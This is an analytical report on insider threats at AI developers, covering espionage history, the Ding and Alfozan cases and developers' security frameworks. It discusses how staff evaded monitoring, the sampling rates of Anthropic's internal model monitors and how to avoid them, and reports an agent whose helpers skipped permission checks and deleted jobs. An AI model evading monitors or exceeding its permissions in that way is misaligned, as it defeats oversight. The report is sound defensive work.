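Katherine Herbig's reports for PERSEREC, a Defense Department centre that studies personnel security, cover Americans known to have spied since 1947. Most had already passed the government's vetting and held a security clearance when they began spying. Two of the most damaging, Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, were experienced officers when they offered to spy for Moscow.

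A high share of clearance holders among known spies doesn't prove that clearances don't work. People without a clearance have few secrets to sell, so most spies would hold one whether vetting was excellent or useless. Millions of Americans have held clearances since 1947, and the spies Herbig counted number in the low hundreds. Testing vetting fairly would require knowing how many rejected applicants would have become spies, and nobody has that number.

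The reports strengthen the case for continuous vetting, although Ames and Hanssen evaded that too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that Ames passed lie detector tests. Hanssen searched the FBI's database for his name to check whether he was under investigation, and avoided jobs that required a polygraph. His work in counterintelligence made both easier, and members of an AI developer's insider threat team would have similar advantages. At the very least, someone outside that team should vet its members and review their search logs.

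*Seven Science-Based "Commandments" for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* draws on 35 years of studies by PERSEREC and others. It concludes that some insider threats are now better understood but that significant gaps remain, and it argues for more attention to human behaviour rather than a purely technological approach.

### How organisations fail

Bunn and Sagan, who had disagreed about extra guards in 2004, wrote the academy's guide to insider threats together ten years later. They drew ten lessons from failures at nuclear sites and in armies, banks and intelligence agencies. They also found that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, which is especially relevant to the theft of model weights.

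The most common pattern in these cases is that someone saw a warning and did nothing. Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist, told colleagues for years that he approved of suicide bombers, and the FBI had intercepted his emails to a foreign terrorist. In 2009 he shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in Texas. Removing an officer took a lot of paperwork, his skills were scarce, and his superiors knew that he would soon transfer to another base. His official reviews were all positive, and the detailed files on him stayed with his local unit, which destroyed them when he moved on.

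The same thing could happen at an AI company short of senior engineers. A manager worried about a brilliant colleague may find it easier to recommend him to another team than to start an inquiry, and the new team will see only the recommendation.

The guide cites a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. This doesn't show how well such worries predict sabotage, because the study covered only people who went on to commit it, not harmless employees who also worry their colleagues. The study's other main finding was that in 92% of cases the sabotage came after a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a quarrel. Without having to predict anyone's behaviour, an employer can treat people decently at those moments and cut off a dismissed employee's access the same hour.

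Honest staff can also become a threat under coercion. In 2004 robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The robbers held the families of two managers hostage, and the managers opened the vault. Prosecutors later accused one of them of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

In this case the two-person rule worked as designed but still failed, because its designers had assumed that the two people would not come under pressure at the same time. Vetting wouldn't have helped either, but a delay might have. If any large copy of model weights takes at least several days to complete, kidnappers have to hold a family for that long without anyone noticing.

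Conspiracies are also more common than many security managers believe. They made up about 10% of the crimes in one database in the guide, yet when Bunn surveyed nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. The database covers only discovered crimes, and a conspiracy may be easier to discover than a lone thief, so the true share could be lower. Even so, conspiracies are too common for a company to design its controls on the assumption that insiders act alone.

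Some controls were not applied in practice. At one Russian nuclear institute, staff passed through an American radiation detector and then a less sensitive Russian one on their way to the vault. Every Thursday, work in the next building released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so staff turned it off. Any insider would have known this and could have timed a theft for a Thursday.

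At the Y-12 site in Tennessee, which stores bomb-grade uranium, a new alarm system gave ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and hammered on the wall of the main storage building before anyone responded. The guards inside heard the noise and assumed it was construction work. A developer whose logging software flags hundreds of harmless actions a day faces the same base-rate problem and can expect its staff to ignore alerts too.

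Y-12 also shows how mock attacks can mislead. Until 2003 the company that guarded the site received excellent scores and $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in exercises. Investigators then found that managers had told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the mock attackers would target. Several participants said defenders had disabled their laser sensors so that they could not be counted as killed. Nevo's quarterly mock attacks on AI companies would be of little use if the companies knew the date or could win a contract by scoring well.

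Bunn and Sagan picked these cases because they are instructive, so the list can't show how often controls fail. They describe serious insider problems as relatively rare. But a single well-documented failure can show where a control can break by disproving an assumption, for example that two managers will never both open a vault for a thief, or that colleagues will report a man who talks about holy war.

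### Dangerous pathogens and the anthrax letters

Research on dangerous pathogens resembles AI research more closely than weapons work does. It takes place in universities and companies as well as government laboratories, its purpose is usually beneficial, and a thief can grow more of a pathogen from a stolen sample.

In autumn 2001 someone posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, infecting at least 22 people and killing five of them. The Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges. The case against him was circumstantial, and in 2011 the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

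If the department was right, the attacker was a trusted expert on the disease he spread. Bunn and Sagan think he probably wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, and in his own vaccine work, rather than to kill people. Screening for loyalty to a foreign enemy would have missed that motive. An AI researcher would be a similar kind of insider if they released a dangerous model to prove that the public should fear it.

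A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists reviewed Ivins's medical records and reported in 2011 that he had a long history of serious mental illness. That history began before the Army hired him and would have disqualified him from a clearance if officials had known about it. He had told some of the people who treated him things that alarmed them. He had authorised the Army to see his records, but the Army did not follow up properly.

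The panel had a great advantage over the Army because it knew whom to look at and what he was accused of. It did not examine the records of other scientists at the laboratory, some of whom must also have had psychiatric treatment and never hurt anyone. A rule excluding everyone with such a history would remove many harmless people and lead others to avoid doctors. The military's practice of suspending people temporarily, without punishment, seems wiser, but it works only if somebody reads the files.

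Congress responded to the letters by tightening the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register, and everyone with access needs a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks them against criminal, immigration and other databases. The law bars several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, unlawful drug users and anyone a court has committed to a mental institution. Approval lasts up to three years.

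This check is much lighter than those the nuclear programmes use, with no interview and no routine review of medical records. It can cover thousands of scientists at hundreds of laboratories, but it finds only people who already have an official record. Ivins presumably passed it, because he kept working with anthrax for several years after the requirement took effect.

In 2012 the government added a second layer for the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, which include anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories must now assess whether people are suitable before giving them access, keep assessing them afterwards, and have a way for staff to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. Each laboratory designs its own procedure. Scientists have complained that the pathogen rules burden their research, but a similar two-layer system would be practical for AI. Everyone who uses a sensitive model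 would get a quick database check, and the few who handle the most dangerous versions would get closer attention.

There has been no comparable attack from an American laboratory since 2001, but this is only weak evidence that the rules work. If such attacks happened about once every 50 years without the rules, the chance of having none in 25 years would still be about 60%.

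## Insider cases at AI companies

AI companies have a much shorter record of insider cases than weapons laboratories do, and most of what the public knows about these cases comes from court papers. The fullest account comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, an engineer who copied Google's designs for its AI data centres.

### A year of copying at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps the chips in its data centres run efficiently. His job gave him access to confidential designs for the chips and the software that manages them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began uploading files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He pasted text from Google's documents into the notes program on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. This helped him avoid detection by the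 software Google used to monitor files leaving its network.

The indictment cited more than 500 files. By the trial, the government's figure was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said 105 of these contained trade secrets. The trade secrets in the charges covered chips, networking equipment and the software that runs thousands of chips together, but not model weights.

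In June 2022 a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent five months in China that winter and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large AI computing clusters. The indictment says he didn't tell Google about either company.

Google first noticed Ding uploading files on 2 December 2023, when he added more to a second personal account. Questioned by an investigator six days later, he said he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, but he didn't mention the earlier uploads. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Later that month, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

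Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. Staff locked his laptop, searched his network activity records and found the year of uploads. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI carried out its first search the day before the flight.

Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at his office while he was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at work. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) gives the dates as 4, 6 and 8 December, the last being the day he signed the statement about deleting his files.

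### What the court found

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit a foreign government. In June Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported that he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. In August Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding had the Chinese government in mind when he copied the files.

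Some press reports in the autumn still said that Ding had stolen the secrets for China, but that is no longer a finding of the court after the August ruling. His plans did involve the Chinese state by late 2023, when he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, but that was months after the main thefts.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months too lenient. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. He is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

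His lawyers argued that he had already lost his career and might have to leave the country. That prospect probably deters an engineer who wants to stay in Silicon Valley, but it would do little to deter someone who plans to be in Beijing before anyone checks the logs.

### Which controls could have stopped him

Ding would almost certainly have passed vetting when he was hired. He had lived in the United States since 2010, worked for several technology companies and been at Google for three years before the first known upload.

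The data transfer limits that protect model weights wouldn't have helped either, because text files are small and he took about 25 documents a week on average, no more than many engineers read. A two-person rule for opening design documents would have caught him only if a colleague had questioned why he wanted them, and no company could apply such a rule to ordinary reading.

Need-to-know access might have reduced the damage, but the prosecution and defence disagreed about how far Google applied it. According to the indictment, only employees whose jobs related to the subject could open the trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports the defence's reply that many of the documents were open to more than 160,000 employees and contractors, and that Google's confidentiality labels were muddled. Both sides had reason to exaggerate,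 because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The verdict means that the jury thought Google had done enough, but jurors didn't have to decide how many people had access. If the defence was right and 1 person in 1,000 is hostile, about 160 hostile people could have read those documents.

Google's best chance of catching the thefts earlier was to search the logs it already had. They contained evidence of the uploads from the start, but investigators searched them only after hearing about the conference. If they had done so on 8 December, when they already knew that he had sent company files to a personal account, they would have found the thefts three weeks sooner and before he resigned. A developer can automate this search, so that one confirmed upload triggers a check of everything the person has copied since joining.

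Chhabria also wrote that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" when explaining why it didn't prove collusion with a government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description is rather alarming for a security team, because a thief who worked like that still went unnoticed for a year and a half at a company with guards, badge records and analysts looking for odd behaviour.

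### The recorder in the conference room

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident who worked as an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that in late September he hid an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI found the device and later dismissed him. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to illegally intercepting communications.

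According to the Justice Department's account in Mint, Alfozan had researched how to build a recorder and where to put it. Investigators reportedly found similar parts when they searched his home and devices, along with photographs of other places inside OpenAI, including a second room used for sensitive meetings. According to a court filing described in a Reuters report on NDTV, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. The filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool at OpenAI to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers there.

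His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors had charged him only under a law on recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. The contact with the Saudi royal may suggest a motive, but no court has found that he was working for anyone.

If the allegations are true, even the strictest controls on weights would not have caught him. An engineer can enter a conference room without touching a protected system, and the shielded Red Zones in the draft SL5 standard cover computers that can reach covered models, not every room where executives talk. Regular searches for hidden devices and limits on which staff can enter executives' meeting rooms alone would be more useful.

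The draft's rule on foreign contacts is harder to judge. It would have required someone at SenL-3 or above to report the approach from the Saudi royal, which a person planning to plant a recorder would presumably not do. But the rule gives an employer a simple reason to suspend access once it learns of an unreported contact, without proving spying.

The alleged use of the AI tool is a newer problem. An employee who wanted to know which executives would be in Riyadh once had to ask several people, one of whom might have wondered why, but can now ask an AI tool with access to the company's documents. Developers could restrict such a tool to information the user is already allowed to see, and could check its logs for questions unrelated to the user's job.

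Foreign states can recruit employees of San Francisco technology companies. In 2022 a jury found that Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, had spied for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private details of users linked to critics of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. He received a 42-month prison sentence.

### People who take files to their next job

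Most disputes over insiders involve rival employers rather than foreign states. Elon Musk's company xAI sued an engineer who had left for OpenAI, claiming that he took confidential files. OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over similar claims about employees who changed jobs, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article in Mint. These civil claims are much weaker evidence than a conviction, partly because companies also use lawsuits to slow down competitors.

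The best-established case is that of Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving cars, who downloaded thousands of files from a password-protected server before leaving in 2016 and later worked for Uber. He pleaded guilty to one count of stealing a trade secret, and prosecutors dropped the other 32 counts. According to the US Department of Justice, the judge called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. He sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison in 2020, but President Trump pardoned Levandowski before he served any of it.

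Waymo, as Google's self-driving business became known, said in its 2017 lawsuit that its suspicions grew when a supplier mistakenly copied it on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked very like Waymo's own. The company then searched its records and found the downloads, as Google did with Ding.

Departing staff are easier to check than spies because the company knows when they are leaving. It can examine what they copied over the past few months, cut off their access on the day they resign and ask where any missing files are. RAND's security scale calls for exit procedures at levels as low as SL2. These procedures work less well against someone who copies files long before resigning, and they don't protect what the person remembers. Knowledge of which experiments failed may be the most valuable thing a researcher takes to another developer.

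### False names and borrowed logins

North Korea sends IT workers to take remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities and pass much of their pay to the government. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping them. She kept employers' laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be logging in from the United States. Her scheme placed workers at more than 300 American companies.

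KnowBe4, a security training firm, hired one of these workers in 2024 for its internal AI team. According to the firm, he passed four video interviews and a background check because he was using a real American's stolen identity. When his new laptop arrived, he began loading malicious software onto it. KnowBe4's security software raised an alarm, and the firm cut off his access the same evening. It said he had taken no data.

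In another case, the Justice Department alleged in June 2025 that an overseas worker had accessed technical files at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Both firms hired for the kinds of jobs that leading AI developers also advertise, though neither trains leading AI models.

These workers intend to deceive from the first day, so checks at hiring should do the most good. A background check on paper only confirms that the stolen identity belongs to a respectable person. Meeting the candidate in person and comparing his face with his documents would stop most such attempts, at little expense for a job that gives access to weights. Remote interviews are also becoming less useful as a test of skill. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using its Claude models to prepare for coding interviews and then to do the job.

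A contractor who has given their real name and has a valid login may cause a different problem if that login gives access to too much. This seems to have happened with the data-labelling contractors who, The Next Web reported, accessed Anthropic models outside their assigned work. They didn't need to defeat any screening, so granting access to each model separately, and ending it when the task ended, would have protected Anthropic better than a longer background check.

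### How the cases came to light

The table sets out the individual cases for which there is a reasonably clear account of how the employer found out.

| Case | Access | Route | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google (convicted of theft) | Engineer working on AI data centres | Copied text into notes and uploaded PDFs | An alert on a late upload, then news of his investor pitch |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (pleaded not guilty) | Engineer | Allegedly hid an audio recorder | OpenAI found the device |
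| Levandowski, Google (pleaded guilty) | Senior engineer on self-driving cars | Downloaded files before leaving | A supplier's misdirected email, by Waymo's account |
| False recruit, KnowBe4 (the firm's own account) | Newly hired remote engineer | Loaded malicious software | Security software on his laptop |

Background checks exposed none of these people, but that doesn't show the checks are ineffective, because the table leaves out anyone who was turned away at hiring. Luck played a large part in at least two of the discoveries. Ding pitched to investors in public, and a supplier sent an email to the wrong people. A more careful thief might have left the same traces in the logs without giving anyone a reason to read them.

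The four cases also include only people who were caught. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies, told the *Journal* that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He may be right, but he offered no evidence, and his firm sells help with the problem. Companies have good reasons to deal quietly with suspected employees, particularly before a public share offering. *AI Security Priorities* recommends shared systems for reporting incidents, which would give a better count if companies used them honestly.

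Most of the known cases involve secrets in documents or conversations, and none is a proven theft of a leading model's weights. Companies may guard the weights better, or weights may be less useful to the kind of thief who is prosecuted. Someone starting a company, as Ding was, needs to know how to build a large computing cluster, and would struggle to sell customers a copy of Google's model without attracting attention. An intelligence service could use stolen weights in secret and would be less likely to be caught. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how well any developer would withstand the attack that RAND's top two security levels are meant to stop.

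### Who could read what at OpenAI

Some of the most detailed evidence about everyday access comes from people who worked with the controls. In November 2026, a Reuters report carried by NDTV cited five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said employees had been warning the company's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

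Their main complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The company kept most of its code in one enormous shared repository. Its size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. Research documents were also widely available on GitHub, where programmers share code, and on Slack, the company's messaging service. Three of the people added that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers test new models. Employees often altered these tools for their own work, and the changes weren't always checked.

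OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store contains only part of the company's code and none of the model weights. It said it had restricted access to sensitive research and now regularly reviews its internal tools. A spokeswoman called OpenAI one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

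The five spoke anonymously, and people who lost an argument inside a company may remember its security as worse than it was. But NDTV does not quote OpenAI denying that the shared store exists or that access to it was broad. The disagreement is mostly about how much valuable material it contained. Some of the complaints are also about past practice, while the company's reply mainly describes current practice, so both accounts could be largely true.

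Wide access also helps outsiders, since anyone who steals an employee's login can see whatever that employee can. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's Slack and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only channels open to the whole company. If so, staff had posted those details where every employee could read them. Afterwards, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, shared a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with some board members.

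In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached the shared code repository. A start-up called Cathedral Systems said in October that it had got into Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models, but Anthropic described the stolen data as business contacts and basic account records.

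Need-to-know access limits would have reduced the reach of all three intrusions, because they restrict what both disloyal employees and intruders with stolen accounts can open. Vetting would not have helped, since the employees whose accounts the intruders used may have been trustworthy.

OpenAI has started to change. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, took charge of securing its internal systems, and one source said that in August he moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work. That is a large commitment for a company that "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to former researcher Will DePue. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, so management may have acted more out of fear of its own models than in response to years of complaints about spies.

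### Hiring people who used to catch spies

Developers are also recruiting from intelligence agencies. Revelio Labs, which tracks job advertisements, told Reuters that leading AI firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, began openly advertising counter-intelligence jobs in the past couple of years. Most pay between $200,000 and about $500,000, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, on its board in 2024. Anthropic has added a former deputy director of the CIA and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA to a council that advises it on national security.

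Former spy-catchers can recognise an approach from a spy that an engineer would mistake for friendliness. OpenAI's staff training includes a story about a stranger who regularly brings a child to a playground and asks a parent there about work. The company tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use screens that neighbours on a train can't read, and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has recruited a cleaner. It also warns them about spies who offer sex or romance. Anthropic and Google give similar warnings. This is sensible, given how much the experts RAND consulted worried about careless talk, but there are no public figures on whether trained employees report more approaches or give away less information.

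Cheaper measures may be as effective. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, advised developers in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) to start by listing their confidential data and who has access to it. Such a list might have shown whether 160,000 people could open Google's chip designs in 2022.

The new specialists have the least power over top executives. Aernout Reijmer, who ran security at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML until 2025, guessed that 90% of companies ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive because it sounds like a James Bond film. The risk became harder to dismiss in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid press reports of an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security chiefs, told Reuters that security teams "don't have a veto" over what executives do.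 A board could at least have its head of security report to it directly, so that a warning about the chief executive doesn't have to go through the chief executive's office.

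## What companies and laws now require

Few laws govern who may have access to an AI developer's new model. Developers write most of the rules on staff themselves. California and New York have passed laws requiring them to publish and follow those rules, but neither state sets a minimum standard.

### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

In its 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic proposed that nobody at an AI developer should have permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a colleague for it, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time.

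By October 2024 Anthropic planned much more, though it called the plans non-binding. They included several levels of staff clearance, compartments for training methods as well as weights, and fake model weights to attract thieves. Anthropic also planned regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices, which might find a recorder like the one Alfozan allegedly hid at OpenAI. Anthropic (2026) still lists these plans on the page where it records changes to its policy.

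Anthropic made a firmer promise in its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for model weights. The standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but on 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed it to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

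Anthropic's description of the change as minor is hard to accept, because the exclusion covers the people who handle the weights and are best placed to steal them. Still, if a company can't stop such people, it is better for it to admit this than to keep a promise it can't fulfil.

Anthropic has kept the exclusion of sophisticated insiders through two rewrites of the related reporting. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. In August, Anthropic published a new risk report. According to a review of that report by the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), sophisticated insiders are still out of scope, and Anthropic believes that no leading developer can yet defend against them.

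The July policy contains a much stricter rule about insiders, but only as a recommendation for the whole industry. It would apply once AI could replace all of a developer's researchers at a competitive cost, or had roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Every developer should then be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee with the greatest possible access would get no significant help towards a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require compartmentalization, controls or monitoring that apply to everyone "up to and including the company’s CEO".

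This is one of the few written rules that would restrain a chief executive, but Anthropic's commitment to it depends on what its rivals do. If Anthropic builds such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety along these lines. The promise ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, for example because a rival has caught up.

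The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including second-person approval, limits on data transfers, physical security keys, a list of permitted software and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but removed them from the public version, along with any indication of which six, so outsiders can't tell whether second-person approval has exceptions.

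Under its July policy, Anthropic shares its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. This lets many people object if the public version misleads, but it also tells them where the weak points are. Accepting that insider risk to have more employees check the company's work seems reasonable as long as the most dangerous details stay with a smaller group.

### How much of the traffic anyone reads

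Since Anthropic's protections don't extend to its most trusted staff, a good deal depends on monitoring them. The August report gives figures for two automated monitors that read how staff and AI agents use models inside the company. One sees both the request and the model's response, and reads these shares, according to ai.rud.is:

| Internal use of models | Share the monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
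| Other traffic in which a model uses tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The other monitor checks only the model's side. It covers all output from common agent tools when the model reasons at length, and 5% of similar output elsewhere.

If the monitor picks requests at random, there is about an 18% chance that it will read at least one of 100 suspicious requests an employee makes in the 0.2% group. For ten suspicious actions through a common coding agent, the chance is 94%. An employee who knew the rates could choose the less watched route. Even when the monitor reads a suspicious request, the problem may go unnoticed. Software filters the alerts and sends about 50 cases a week to human reviewers, who specialise in controlling AI systems and may not recognise a spy.

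An Anthropic employee unintentionally caused damage by giving an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging or monitoring the employee's use of AI. Because of some old instructions, the agent started helpers that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. A hostile employee with the same account could have deleted the jobs on purpose and left as little evidence.

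Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have blocked this, and it reports in its post on alignment and security that monitoring now covers most other internal use of agents based on its leading models. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets the more ambitious goal of having, by 1 January 2027, central records of all its critical development work and using AI systems to search them for worrying behaviour by people as well as models. The company calls such goals public targets rather than hard commitments. If it succeeds, its investigators will face the base-rate problem on a huge scale and will need a good way to choose which alerts to read.

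Contractors have faced weaker controls than employees. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for Anthropic's data-labelling vendors used its models without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Only the vendors had vetted these workers. If 1 in 1,000 were hostile, the rate assumed earlier for illustration, the group would have included about 50 hostile people.

The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations it had kept from roughly 133 million exchanges. The search flagged 62 that were not part of authorised testing, and the company found no sign of worrying misuse in them. This result is reassuring, but the company was lucky to have kept the transcripts. The filters were off for eleven months, and vetting by a vendor did not alert the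 company.

### What the other developers promise

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards that a model needs as its abilities grow. Delaney and colleagues quote its requirement that safeguards withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". OpenAI wrote in a 2024 post about its research systems that staff need approval from more than one person to reach the storage that holds model weights, and that their access expires unless they renew it. These controls are compatible with the complaints that OpenAI's staff made to Reuters, which were mostly about code and research documents, because a company can restrict access to its weights while thousands of people can still read how to build its next model.

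Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels (SL). Version 3.0, from September 2025, recommends SL2 for a model that could give serious help to someone making a weapon of mass destruction, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. RAND's scale covers disgruntled employees only from SL3, so the SL2 recommendation is weak on insiders. The framework also treats some uses inside the company as dangerous in themselves, and describes extra measures for cases where a model might undermine human control.

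Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, deals with access more directly. If Meta judges a model "high" risk, only a core research team may use it. For a "critical" model, Meta would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. These are good rules, but they apply only after someone has assessed the risk, so they don't cover early tests done before then.

xAI's framework of August 2025 sets its standard by the attacker. Security must be good enough to stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state from taking critical information about its models. That could include an ordinary disgruntled employee. It leaves out anyone whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited, much as Anthropic's exclusion does.

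The table compares what the companies have published. "Not stated" means the framework contains no specific rule, though the company may have an unpublished one.

| Developer | Vetting | Access to weights | Two-person approval | Monitoring | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Clearance levels, no public criteria | Temporary, for a stated reason | Yes | Central logs, and a sample of internal AI use | Yearly review of procedures, and of some risk reports |
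| OpenAI | No public criteria | Temporary, expires | Yes | Yes, in outline | Outside security testers |
| Google DeepMind | Through RAND's levels | Through RAND's levels | Through RAND's levels | Through RAND's levels | Not stated |
| Meta | Not stated | Small team for high-risk models | Not stated | Not stated | Experts consulted on risks |
| xAI | Not stated | Must resist non-state thieves | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

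The vetting column has the fewest entries. None of the five companies has published which debts, convictions or foreign ties would disqualify someone from access to its model weights. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a spy could use the criteria to prepare, but the US government publishes its guidelines for security clearances and still denies some applicants.

Anthropic's outside checks are also narrower than they look. The yearly review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. Outside review of a risk report is required only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version omits something important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review.

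### Europe's code asks for background checks

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to secure the models properly. A voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

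The code has a short section on insiders, which Delaney and colleagues note also covers models that try to copy themselves or sabotage the company. It calls for four measures:

- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased model weights or the systems that control that access
- training for staff on insider threats
- isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out
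- checks on training data for signs of tampering

Another section requires companies to approve each person who can access the weights, review the list at least every six months and limit how many people can read the weights directly. A signatory may substitute other measures if they work equally well.

For the invented model Heron, the background checks would cover all fifty engineers with accounts on the training cluster, the administrators who give out those accounts, and contractors in either group. They wouldn't cover the biologist who uses the version without safeguards, because she never accesses the weights. The draft SL5 standard has no separate rule for such versions either.

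The code doesn't specify how thorough the checks must be or how often a company must repeat them, so a single criminal records search at hiring might be enough to comply. Because most known insiders turn against their employer after they join, reviewing access every six months may well do more good than the background check.

Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a description of all their security measures, and explain how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop other models. This information goes to officials, not the public. An official comparing several of these descriptions could see which companies check their contractors themselves and which leave it to vendors. Nobody outside can currently make that comparison.

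### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by "internal or external parties", which includes their own staff. It must also cover risks from internal use, and developers must review whether their safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively inside the company.

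New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text on these points and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues point out that developers in both states have to follow the plan they publish, but the plan doesn't have to meet any minimum standard. A company would break the law if it promised to vet everyone and didn't, but it could comply by promising very little and keeping to that. The laws could therefore discourage a careful company from writing down an ambitious rule for its staff.

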